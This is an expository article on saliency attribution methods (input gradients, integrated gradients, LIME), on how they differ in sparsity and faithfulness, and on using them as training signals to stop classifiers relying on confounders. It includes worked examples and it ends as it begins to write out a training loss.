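# Saliency Explanations as Training Signals: LIME, Integrated Gradients and Input Gradients

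## What are saliency explanations, and why train on them?

A saliency explanation is a list of scores that estimate how much each part of the input mattered to one prediction by a machine-learning model. For a photo that a network has labelled "wolf", the parts are pixels or patches of pixels; for a newsgroup post, they are words. Researchers call this list an attribution, and they call an attribution drawn over an image a saliency map.

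Most people use attributions to inspect a finished model. An eye specialist may want to see which spots on a retinal scan led a network to its diagnosis, and an engineer may want to know whether a classifier relies on an irrelevant feature. But *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), an early paper on saliency maps for image networks, already ended with a plan to incorporate the maps into training. If a computable score shows that a model relies on the wrong part of the input, a training procedure can reduce that score. How well this works depends a good deal on the choice of score, because attribution methods calculate quite different things.

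### Input gradients

For an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ with $d$ features, $f(x)$ is the single model output of interest, such as the score for "wolf". The input gradient is the list of partial derivatives $\partial f / \partial x_i$. Each entry measures how fast the output changes as feature $i$ changes and the others stay fixed. In a linear model, these are the coefficients. A neural network's input gradient can be computed in a single backward pass, with the same machinery that training already uses. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) also interpret the gradient geometrically in *Right for the Right Reasons*, as perpendicular to the decision boundary, the surface where the model switches from one class to another.

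A small change to an input can fail to show how much the input matters, because the function may be flat at that point. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a one-variable network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, although the output's whole value comes from $x$.

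### Integrated gradients

Their remedy was to stop looking at a single point. Integrated gradients require a reference input $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal: a black image, for instance, or a text whose word vectors are all zero. The method walks in a straight line from the reference to the actual input, averages the input gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance each feature has travelled:

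$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores add up to the change in output, $\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$, a property known as completeness. To see why, let $h(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output along the path. By the chain rule, $h'(\alpha)$ is the sum over all features of $(x_i - x'_i)$ times the partial derivative of $f$ with respect to feature $i$ at that point on the path. Integrating this sum from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the scores, which therefore equals $h(1) - h(0)$, the change in output.

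Implementations approximate the integral with a sum over points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, and they advise users to check the total and add points if it is too far off.

The choice of reference changes the answer, though. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) use the example of $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With the reference (0, 0), integrated gradients split the credit evenly, ½ and ½. With the reference (1, 0), all the credit goes to $x_2$, since only $x_2$ changes along that path. The formula also means that, with a black reference, every black pixel in an image scores exactly zero, regardless of how the model uses it.

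Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight path by arguing that it is the only single path that treats interchangeable features alike. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they supply new sets of conditions that uniquely identify the method. Those conditions still depend on a reference that someone has chosen. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and the mathematics of integrated gradients is consistent with that conclusion.

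### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) does not use derivatives. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced it as a method for explaining any classifier that one can run, including those without a useful gradient, such as random forests.

LIME first cuts the input into pieces that a person can recognise. These are words for text and superpixels for images, where a superpixel is a patch of similar neighbouring pixels that go on or off as one unit. LIME then draws random masks, which are lists of ones and zeros that record which pieces stay. For each mask, it builds the altered input by dropping the missing words or greying out the missing superpixels, runs the model on it and records the output. Altered inputs closer to the original should count for more, so LIME gives each sample $z$ a proximity weight $\pi(z) = \exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$,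 where $D$ is its distance from the original and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off.

LIME's last step is a linear fit. It chooses a weight $w_i$ for each piece so that the sum of the weights of the pieces present is as close as possible to the model's output, with squared errors multiplied by $\pi$. These weights are the attribution, and at most $K$ of them may differ from zero. Lasso, a form of regression that drives small weights to zero, selects the $K$ pieces, and an ordinary least-squares fit then sets their weights. Ribeiro and colleagues set $K$ to 10 in most of their experiments because, they argued, no reader can take in hundreds of contributions. The resulting attribution is sparse, with most features scoring zero or not appearing, whereas an input gradient is usually dense, with a non-zero score for nearly every feature.

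Running the model so many times can be slow. In 2016, explaining one random forest prediction with 5,000 samples took under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining one prediction from Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes. The choice of pieces also limits what LIME can express. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model calls sepia-toned photos "retro", no list of present and absent superpixels will explain why.

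SHAP and Grad-CAM also come up often in this literature. SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), scores each feature by its Shapley value, a concept from game theory. This is the feature's average contribution over all the orders in which the features could join the input. *Grad-CAM* (2016) uses the gradients flowing into the last convolutional layer of an image network to produce a coarse map of the important regions.

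### One function, three answers

A function of two features is small enough to score by hand. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1, x_1) + 0.1\, x_2$$

at the point (2, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference. The first term is the flattening function of Sundararajan and colleagues in another notation. The output is 1.1 at the point and 0 at the reference.

The function is flat in $x_1$ at $x_1 = 2$, so its derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 0 there. Its derivative with respect to $x_2$ is 0.1 everywhere. The input gradient attribution is therefore (0, 0.1).

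For integrated gradients, the path runs through the points $(2\alpha, \alpha)$. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 1 along the first half of the path, where $x_1$ is below 1, and 0 along the second half. Its average is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1. For $x_2$, the average derivative is 0.1 and the distance is 1, which gives 0.1. The attribution is (1, 0.1), which sums to 1.1 as it should.

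LIME turns features on and off, and here turning a feature off means setting it to 0. The four possible masks give outputs of 1.1 with both features on, 1 with only $x_1$, 0.1 with only $x_2$, and 0 with neither. If the explanation can use only one feature ($K = 1$), LIME selects $x_1$, which adds 1 to the output whether or not $x_2$ is on, so the attribution is (1, 0).

| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | What the score measures |
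|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0 | 0.1 | effect of a tiny change at the point |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0.1 | share of the change since the reference |
| LIME, one feature allowed | 1 | 0 | effect of presence, for the features that make the list |

(There is some small print to the last row. It holds exactly if the linear model includes a constant term, which soaks up the average effect of $x_2$, and if the weighted masks switch the two features independently. Ribeiro and colleagues write their model without the constant. In that case, with all four masks counting equally, the score of $x_1$ comes out as 1.05.)

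All of these answers are correct, but someone who read the input gradient as a ranking of importance would conclude that only $x_2$ matters, when $x_1$ accounts for ten elevenths of the output. The gradient is zero for $x_1$ because the function is flat in $x_1$ at this input, while LIME's weight for $x_2$ is zero because LIME left out a slightly useful feature when selecting which ones to include. A training procedure that took a zero to mean that the model does not use the feature would be wrong in both cases.

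### Confounders and Decoy MNIST

People want to train on such scores because many different rules can fit the same correct labels. Ross's (2018) master's thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, retells a parable about a father who stands with his son on a motorway bridge and calls out whenever a sports car goes by. After ten minutes, the boy shouts "sports car" at an old red Beetle. All the sports cars had been red, so the boy's mistaken rule fitted every example he had seen.

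Redness here is a confounder, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but not in the world. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point with a car classifier that could rely on either the body of the car or the highway behind it. Ordinary training rewards correct answers, so nothing stops the model from using the highway alone as long as the highway predicts the label. Ross also describes a model that learned that asthma lowers pneumonia patients' risk of death, because hospitals had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care and the treatment had worked.

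Ordinary testing can miss a model's reliance on confounders, since test data usually come from the same source as the training data and contain the same confounders. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It got 94% right on held-out posts, but only 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects. LIME highlighted words such as "Posting", which occurs in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them in the atheism class. They also deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photos in which every wolf and no husky had snow behind it. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier after seeing its predictions, and 3 did after also seeing LIME's explanations. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

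In found cases like the newsgroup posts, nobody can be sure how much of the failure comes from the confounder. So Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez made Decoy MNIST, a dataset to which they added a confounder deliberately. They started from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and put a 4×4 grey patch in a randomly chosen corner of every image. In the training images, the patch has shade $255 - 25y$ for the digit $y$, so it ranges from 255 for a 0 down to 30 for a 9. In the test images, the shade is random.

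A small network with two hidden layers reaches 98% accuracy in training and 96% in testing on plain MNIST. On Decoy MNIST, the same network reaches 99.6% in training and 55% in testing. The patch made the training task a little easier but lowered test accuracy by 41 percentage points, since it carries no information in the test images. Random guessing among ten classes would score about 10%, so the network was still using the digits and had learned some mixture of the two rules. In one test image that Ross and colleagues show, the network mistakes a 7 for a 3, and both LIME and the input gradient highlight the patch.

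### Training on explanations

The obvious way to fix a known confounder is to remove it. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this with crowd workers who knew nothing about machine learning. The workers looked at LIME's explanations of the newsgroup classifier and crossed out words that seemed irrelevant, and the researchers retrained the classifier without those words. After three rounds, which took a worker just under eleven minutes in total, the classifier did better on the web pages.

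Crossing out irrelevant features works for words, which are separate columns in a table. Snow is harder because it appears in different places in different photos, and a pixel that shows snow in one may show a wolf's ear in the next. Ross and colleagues therefore mark the irrelevant features of each example with an annotation mask, leaving the input unchanged. They add an explanation penalty to the training loss, which grows with the size of the input gradient inside the marked region. The model can still use the region, but doing so raises the loss, so the method tolerates slightly inaccurate masks. Ross's thesis calls the general strategy of training a model to predict correctly and explain its predictions well "explanation regularization".

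The argument for training on saliency explanations, in both the thesis and the earlier paper, is that if attributions describe what a model does, then constraining the attributions should constrain what the model does. But training adjusts the weights in whatever way lowers the loss, which may not change what the model depends on. The function in the worked example already has a zero gradient for $x_1$ at the point (2, 1), so a penalty on that gradient has nothing to reduce there, and the model goes on depending on $x_1$.

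So the conditional can fail in three ways, because it has three requirements. First, the signal must be usable, meaning that the scores take little enough compute to calculate repeatedly during training and respond smoothly to changes in the weights. Second, the signal must have a real effect on the model. Better test accuracy does not establish this, because a penalty may help for reasons unrelated to the mask. Ross and colleagues note, for example, that shrinking all input gradients, relevant or not, can improve generalization. Third, the attribution must accurately describe what the model does.

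### Faithfulness and plausibility

That last requirement, faithfulness, is easy to confuse with plausibility. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model arrived at its prediction, and plausibility as how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can have either one without the other. Their example is a system with an extra component that writes out reasons for each decision, trained on reasons that people wrote. Its output will sound sensible, but nothing guarantees that it reflects how the system made the decision. They think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on a predicted risk of reoffending and the explanation that comes with it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*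 (2020) more bluntly treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that we can't measure an explanation's faithfulness by asking people to judge it or by checking whether it helps them. People who could judge whether an explanation matches the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. To show that an unfaithful explanation can still help, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking maps and would make better decisions, although every map is false by design.

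Comparing an attribution with a human outline of the object has a similar weakness. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a picture of a cabbage butterfly in which some of the credit falls on the leaf. The attribution method could be at fault, or the network could really be using the leaf because it has learned where such butterflies sit. The researchers found no empirical test that could reliably distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in the attribution method, so they turned to axioms.

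Ross and colleagues call input gradients "necessarily faithful" to the model. This is right in the narrow sense that a derivative is a property of the function itself and involves no sampling or fitting. They add that gradients are only first-order descriptions and can vanish far from the decision boundary. Faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense requires more than a correct derivative, and the gradient (0, 0.1) in the worked example falls short of it. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to be faithful everywhere, and would prefer to grade faithfulness, so that a method could count as faithful enough for a particular model, task or region of inputs.

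This distinction matters when training on explanations because an annotation mask records what a person thinks should matter, so pushing a model's attributions towards the mask makes them more plausible more or less by construction. Suppose the saliency maps for Decoy MNIST no longer highlight the grey patch after such training. The network may have stopped using the patch, or it may still use it while its output has merely become flat around the training images. Accuracy on the test images, where the patch's shade is random, can distinguish the two cases.

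## How do LIME's sparse attributions differ from dense gradients of the same model?

A penalty on attributions can act only on the scores that a method returns, so anyone who wants to train on them needs to know which features get a score and why the rest get zero. The newsgroup classifier that Ross and colleagues trained takes 5,000 word features as input, so its input gradient has 5,000 entries, including some for words that do not occur in the post being classified. LIME, run on the same network and the same post, returns a short list of words. Sometimes this list is roughly the gradient without its unimportant entries, but LIME can give a word a score of zero for several reasons, some of which have nothing to do with the model.

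### Where LIME's zeros come from

Many of the zeros come from a limit $K$ that the user sets on the number of non-zero weights. Ribeiro and colleagues write this limit as a complexity penalty that is zero for up to $K$ non-zero weights and infinite beyond that. Finding the best $K$ pieces exactly is intractable, so they approximate the solution with Lasso. They kept $K$ constant and left the choice of better values to future work. *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) gives the default as 6. With that default, a model that relies on three hundred words would get a list of the same length as one that relies on six.

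The linear fit can also produce zeros, depending on its penalty. Lasso minimises the squared error plus a multiple of $\sum_i |w_i|$, so a piece gets a weight of exactly zero when any other weight would add more to the penalty than it takes off the error. Ridge regression penalises $\sum_i w_i^2$ instead, which is negligible for tiny weights, so it shrinks weights but rarely makes one exactly zero.

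LIME's image software uses ridge regression by default, as Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) point out in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* Nearly every superpixel therefore gets a non-zero weight, and the software usually displays the five with the largest positive weights. The familiar LIME picture, with a few patches highlighted and everything else dark, is sparse because most of the weights aren't shown. Someone who trained on the underlying weights would be using a dense vector, though a short one.

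A LIME explanation is short because it scores superpixels instead of individual input values. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 input values, and Garreau and Mardaoui counted about 60 superpixels per image on average, so LIME discards most of the detail before fitting its surrogate model.

The choice of replacement colour can also give a superpixel a weight near zero. By default, LIME's image software switches a superpixel off by filling it with its own average colour. If the patch is already a uniform colour, the "on" and "off" images are identical, and the weight is near zero however much the model depends on the patch. The grey square in Decoy MNIST is such a patch. LIME did highlight it for Ross and colleagues, so their superpixel must have included some of the black surroundings, or they used a different replacement colour.

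Ross and colleagues noticed that LIME left out many words with sizeable gradients in very long posts. They suggest this may be because the list length is preset and because the number of samples is fixed, which they think is too small to mask every word of a long document even once. As worded, the point about masking is hard to reconcile with the sampler that Ribeiro and colleagues describe. That sampler removes a random number of words, so a typical sample drops about half the document, and 5,000 samples would mask any given word a couple of thousand times.

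LIME's samples provide little evidence about each word separately. When a sample drops half the words, the change in output is the joint effect of removing hundreds of them. The proximity weights favour samples that drop only a few words, but each of those samples tests only those few. A word with a small effect can easily get lost in the noise of the fit, and a zero attribution for that word then reflects the limited number of samples.

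### Measuring sparsity

Counting non-zero scores is a suitable measure of sparsity for LIME, whose scores are often exactly zero. But a network's gradient rarely contains exact zeros, so a gradient with one large entry and 4,999 negligible ones would count as completely dense.

A threshold avoids this. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025), a paper on explanations for text models, uses the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) whose score is at least 0.1 in absolute value. It treats a low share as good but a share of zero as bad, since then every token scored low. However, a fixed threshold depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing every score by ten can make the attribution look sparser, even though the tokens' relative scores stay the same.

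In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) rescale each attribution so that its scores lie between −1 and 1. They then measure the "mass around zero", which is the share of scores between $-r$ and $r$. As $r$ grows from 0 to 1, this share rises quickly for a sparse attribution and slowly for a dense one, and the area under the curve summarises how quickly it rises. If the rescaling divides every score by the largest absolute score, the area is 1 minus the average absolute value of the rescaled scores.

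The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. Sort the features from the smallest absolute score to the largest, and plot the share of the total that the lowest-scoring features hold as you include more and more of them. If all features score the same, the plot is a straight diagonal. If a few features hold nearly everything, it sags far below the diagonal. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) defines the index as twice the area between the plot and the diagonal, and argues that it has the qualities a sparsity measure should have. *H-Sets* (2026), a paper on how features interact in image classifiers, writes it for an attribution $\phi$ with $d$ scores as

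$$G(\phi) = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{|\phi|_{(k)}}{\|\phi\|_1}\cdot\frac{d-k+0.5}{d}$$

where $|\phi|_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest absolute score and $\|\phi\|_1$ is the sum of all the absolute scores.

For the attribution (6, −2, 1, 1), the sorted absolute scores are 1, 1, 2 and 6. They add up to 10, so their shares are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The second fraction in the formula takes the values 7/8, 5/8, 3/8 and 1/8. Multiplying each share by its fraction and adding gives 0.0875 + 0.0625 + 0.075 + 0.075 = 0.3, so $G = 1 - 2(0.3) = 0.4$. The table compares this with the values of $G$ when all the scores are equal and when a method keeps only the largest two scores or the largest one.

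| Attribution | Non-zero scores | Area under the mass-around-zero curve | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| (6, −2, 1, 1) | 4 | 0.583 | 0.4 |
| (6, −2, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.667 | 0.625 |
| (6, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

(Descriptions of the Gini index, including the one in *H-Sets*, often give its range as 0 to 1. With this formula the maximum is $1 - 1/d$, so four features can't score above 0.75.)

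The Gini index depends heavily on the number of features included. Suppose the only four words that matter in a post score 6, −2, 1 and 1, and the other 96 words in the vocabulary score zero. The Gini index is 0.4 for the four words alone and 0.976 for the whole vocabulary. Whether a gradient looks dense can therefore depend on whether the researcher scores the post or the vocabulary.

In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 attribution methods, including LIME, on eight image networks. They measured sparseness, faithfulness, localisation, robustness and running time, and caution that a method that does well on one metric may not do well on the others. They also found that rankings of methods on convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to transformers, the newer type of image network.

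*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compared six methods on six networks and found that their ranking depended on how concentration was measured. Its own variant of integrated gradients had the most concentrated maps by measures such as entropy and compressibility, but only a middling Gini index. Another method, IDGI, had the highest Gini index on five of the six networks. Part of the disagreement may arise because the paper computed the Gini index on a different rendering of the maps than the other measures.

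### LIME and gradients on the same networks

Ross and colleagues compared LIME and input gradients on four datasets. The simplest, Toy Colors, consists of 5×5 colour images in two classes. In one class, the four corner pixels all have the same colour and the three top-middle pixels all have different colours. In the other, neither is true. A network can classify the images by either rule, and the remaining pixels are irrelevant. Both methods highlighted the corners, which suggests that the network had learned the corner rule. Neither picture was dense, because LIME showed only its top six features and the gradient picture included only entries at least 67% as large as the largest one.

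On the 20 Newsgroups posts about atheism and Christianity, the gradients highlighted every word that LIME did, with the same signs and similar weights, plus others that LIME left out. Both methods sensibly linked "church" and "service" to Christianity, but they also linked "13" to Christianity and "edu" to atheism, which doesn't make sense. On longer posts, the gradients highlighted many more words than LIME, but the two methods never contradicted each other. Ross and colleagues show this only with highlighted example posts and do not report a correlation over the whole dataset.

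On Decoy MNIST, both LIME and the gradients exposed the grey patch, but they treated the digit differently. The gradients had finer detail and sometimes marked dark places outside the digit where an extra stroke would change the prediction. LIME was better at showing that the main body of the digit mattered, because it adds and removes large chunks of the image. The two methods test different changes to the image, and the model's prediction can be sensitive to both.

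The methods gave different explanations on Iris-Cancer, a dataset that Ross and colleagues built from two unrelated ones. They joined the examples from two classes of the Iris dataset, which describes flowers with four measurements, to the first 50 examples from each class of a breast cancer dataset with 30 features. The result has 100 rows and 34 features, and either group of features can help predict the label. Their network averaged 92% test accuracy over 350 random splits. When they removed the Iris features from the test set, accuracy fell to 81%, so the network depended on those features at least some of the time.

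The gradients were large for the Iris features, but LIME found only one important feature, which came from the cancer data. Changing how LIME perturbed its inputs did not help. Ross and colleagues concede that this may be a pathological case, since LIME works best when it can switch a small number of meaningful chunks on and off, and a petal length can't naturally be switched off. Still, this is the most informative of their comparisons on real data, because the drop in accuracy provides independent evidence for believing one method over the other.

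The difference in speed was enormous.

| Dataset | Input features | LIME, per explanation | Input gradient, per explanation | Ratio (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris-Cancer | 34 | 0.03 s | 0.000019 s | 1,600 |
| Toy Colors | 75 | 1.03 s | 0.000013 s | 79,000 |
| Decoy MNIST | 784 | 1.54 s | 0.000045 s | 34,000 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 5,000 | 2.59 s | 0.000520 s | 5,000 |

Ross and colleagues measured these times on a laptop, with a different version of LIME for each dataset. They offer the times only as a sense of scale, but that scale matters for training. At these speeds, explaining MNIST's 60,000 training images once would take about 26 hours with LIME and under three seconds with gradients, and a training run goes through the images many times.

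The match between the methods is weaker evidence that gradients are good explanations than Ross and colleagues take it to be, because two methods can agree about a feature that both miss. In the worked example $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1, x_1) + 0.1\,x_2$, the gradient gives $x_1$ a score of zero at the point (2, 1). A version of LIME that only nudged $x_1$, and never switched it off, would also give it zero. The two attributions would match perfectly, and both would be misleading about what the output depends on.

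### Why the methods often agree

There are also mathematical reasons to expect agreement, and they make it even less informative. The easiest case is a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_i \lambda_i x_i$. Let $x'$ be the image with every superpixel switched off, and let $J_j$ be the set of pixels in superpixel $j$. Switching that superpixel on changes the output by the same amount whatever the other superpixels are doing, so a linear fit has no error at all. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that LIME's weight for the superpixel, given enough samples, is

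$$w_j = \sum_{i \in J_j} \lambda_i\,(x_i - x'_i)$$

Each term in this sum is the integrated gradients score of pixel $i$, with $x'$ as the reference, because the derivative of a linear model with respect to pixel $i$ is $\lambda_i$ everywhere. So LIME's weight for a superpixel is exactly the sum of the integrated gradients scores of its pixels.

For a curved function there is no single $\lambda_i$. Garreau and Mardaoui replace it with the average gradient along the straight path between $x'$ and $x$, which gives

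$$w_j \approx \sum_{i \in J_j} \mathrm{IG}_i(x)$$

This is an approximation whose accuracy depends on the model. A test of it compared the five superpixels that LIME ranked highest with the five that had the largest summed integrated gradients. Overlap is the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so 1 means the lists contain the same superpixels. Random choice would give about 0.05.

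On 1,000 small CIFAR-10 images, the overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and only 35% accuracy. For three deeper networks with accuracies of 67% to 70%, it fell to between 0.81 and 0.71. On 1,000 larger photographs, it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2, 0.42 for DenseNet121 and 0.35 for InceptionV3, the largest of the networks. An overlap of 0.35 means that the two lists share between two and three of their five superpixels, which is far better than chance but too little for one list to replace the other. The weights differed even more than the rankings.

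The approximation fails completely for models that aren't smooth. A random forest's output changes in steps, so its gradient and integrated gradients are zero almost everywhere, while LIME can still measure how the output changes when a piece of the input is removed. Garreau and Mardaoui analyse an even simpler stepped model, a shape detector that outputs 1 if every pixel in a fixed shape is bright enough and 0 otherwise. Its gradient is also zero except at the jumps, where it does not exist.

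LIME handles the shape detector well if the whole shape lies inside one superpixel, which then gets a weight of 1. But if the shape is spread over $p$ superpixels and switching off any of them breaks it, each gets a weight of roughly $1/2^{p-1}$, assuming all the samples count about equally. This is because when superpixel $j$ is on, the detector fires only if the other $p - 1$ are also on, which has probability $1/2^{p-1}$, and when $j$ is off, the detector never fires. With ten superpixels, each weight is about 0.002, even though deleting any one of them would take the output from 1 to 0. LIME can therefore give tiny scores to features the detector can't do without, even where it detects something that gradients can't.

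A different theorem links LIME to the plain gradient. Gaudel and colleagues found that LIME can fail when $\sigma$ is shrunk to make it more local, so that only samples very close to the original count. LIME's masks are all-or-nothing, so no altered input is very close to the original. With a small enough $\sigma$, almost all the weight falls on the unaltered input, which leaves effectively nothing to fit. On a random forest trained on a wine dataset, LIME returned all zeros at $\sigma = 0.1$.

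Their remedy, S-LIME (the S is for "smoothed"), replaces on/off switches with dimmers. A superpixel can be 97% present, faded slightly towards black. They show that if you drop the limit on the number of features, the weights of S-LIME tend to the gradient as the fading gets slighter. For tabular data this is the ordinary input gradient. For images it is the gradient with respect to the dimmers, and by the chain rule this is

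$$w_j \to \sum_{i \in J_j} (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Ordinary LIME and LIME with slight fading both add up, over a superpixel, the distance from the reference times a gradient. Ordinary LIME goes all the way to the reference, so it uses roughly the average gradient along the way, while a slight fade uses only the gradient at the image itself. In the example function $f$, fading $x_1$ slightly from 2 changes nothing, but switching it off lowers the output by 1. The theorem also requires removing the sparsity limit, since a feature left off the list has a weight of zero whatever its gradient. It does not apply to text, because a word cannot be partly present.

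In *Attributions Beyond Neural Networks*, Busch, Zečević and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on linear programming problems and found that LIME's output looked more like the gradient as they made the perturbations smaller. They conjecture that it converges to the gradient as the perturbations shrink toward zero. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) prove that a variant of LIME converges to the same explanation as SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input.

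A standard identity shows why. If $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each feature, the best linear fit to $f(x + \varepsilon)$ has slopes $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon f(x+\varepsilon)]/\sigma^2$. Integration by parts shows that these slopes equal $\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)]$, the average gradient over the noisy copies.

### What a sum over pixels can hide

If LIME's weights are roughly sums of pixel scores, they inherit a weakness of sums. Take an image of four pixels, all with value 1, and the linear model

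$$f(x) = 5x_1 - 5x_2 + x_3 + x_4$$

The output is 2. The input gradient is (5, −5, 1, 1), and integrated gradients with a black reference give the same values. Group the pixels into two superpixels, $A = \{1, 2\}$ and $B = \{3, 4\}$, and turn a superpixel off by making it black. LIME gives $A$ a weight of 5 − 5 = 0 and $B$ a weight of 1 + 1 = 2. If LIME is limited to one superpixel, it keeps $B$, which contains the two pixels with the weakest scores under both gradient methods.

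LIME's attribution is accurate, since blacking out all of $A$ leaves the output at 2, but blacking out pixel 1 alone would lower it to −3. The model compares the two pixels in $A$, and LIME can't detect this because it always switches them together. Networks that respond to fine texture often make such comparisons. A penalty on the model's use of $A$ would get no signal from LIME but a strong one from the input gradient.

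Summing can also help. If the scores of neighbouring pixels flip sign at random, adding them removes much of the noise and leaves the patches where the scores have the same sign. We can't tell from the four numbers (5, −5, 1, 1) whether the large pair is noise or a comparison that the model depends on.

### When gradients are the sparser ones

The security study by Warnecke and colleagues complicates the usual contrast between sparse LIME and dense gradients. They ran six attribution methods on four neural networks: Drebin+ and DAMD, which detect Android malware, Mimicus+, which detects malicious PDF files, and VulDeePecker, which detects vulnerabilities in source code. They measured sparsity and also ran a removal test, which deletes the highest-scoring features one after another and records how much of the original class score is left. A lower area under the resulting curve means that the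 method found features the network needed.

| System | Sparsity: LIME | Sparsity: input gradient | Sparsity: integrated gradients | Removal: LIME | Removal: input gradient | Removal: integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | 0.757 | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.580 | 0.472 | 0.446 |
| Mimicus+ | 0.752 | 0.856 | 0.858 | 0.257 | 0.213 | 0.206 |
| DAMD | 0.833 | 0.949 | 0.999 | 0.919 | 0.858 | 0.499 |
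| VulDeePecker | 0.745 | 0.816 | 0.839 | 0.571 | 0.856 | 0.574 |

(Higher is sparser. In the removal test, lower is better.)

Both gradient methods produced sparser attributions than LIME on all four systems. Their attributions were also sparser than those of SHAP, which, like LIME, perturbs inputs.

The settings explain some of this. Warnecke and colleagues ran LIME with 500 samples and a Lasso-type penalty, and they list no cap on the number of features, without which LIME isn't guaranteed to return a short list. DAMD's inputs can contain 520,000 instructions, and 500 samples are far too few to estimate that many weights. Across repeated runs on the same DAMD inputs, LIME's top 50 features overlapped by only 4% on average, so most of each list was sampling noise.

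The measure may also explain some of it. A gradient over 100 features might have one score of 1 and 99 scores of 0.01, while a LIME explanation of the same input has six equal scores and 94 zeros. LIME is sparser by the number of non-zero scores (6 against 100) and by the Gini index (0.94 against 0.49). But the gradient is sparser by the area under the mass-around-zero curve (0.98 against 0.94), which treats the 99 tiny scores as almost zero. So a gradient with few exact zeros can still come out sparser in a table like this one.

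Sparser attributions were not reliably better. On VulDeePecker, the input gradient was sparser than LIME but did far worse in the removal test (0.856 against 0.571), while LIME and integrated gradients were about equal. The methods' top features matched closely on 20 Newsgroups, but on VulDeePecker every method had a different top ten, which is a reason not to generalise from a few posts and a small network.

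Warnecke and colleagues also found that scores can be zero because the linear fit has no change to explain, and no sparsity measure should reward such zeros. Malicious apps tend to have a few telltale features, and deleting those makes the app look benign. Benign apps have no such features, so random deletions rarely change the classification. In Drebin+, only 31% of benign apps had even 5% of their altered copies classified as malicious. For one benign app, SHAP gave every feature a score of zero, while the input gradient highlighted the touchscreen, the launcher and the internet permission, a combination that Warnecke and colleagues consider an artefact of the dataset. By a count of non-zero scores, SHAP's explanation would be the sparsest possible. A penalty on those scores would also be zero, so training would not change the network's use of the artefact.

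## How are input gradients and integrated gradients built into a training loss?

An input gradient costs about as much to compute as a prediction, so a training procedure can afford one for every example at every step. The loss that Ross and colleagues proposed in 2017 makes use of this. It has three terms:

$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_n \sum_k y_{nk} \log \hat y_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lambda_1 \sum_n \sum_d \Big( A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat y_{nk} \Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2}_{\text{weight decay}}$$

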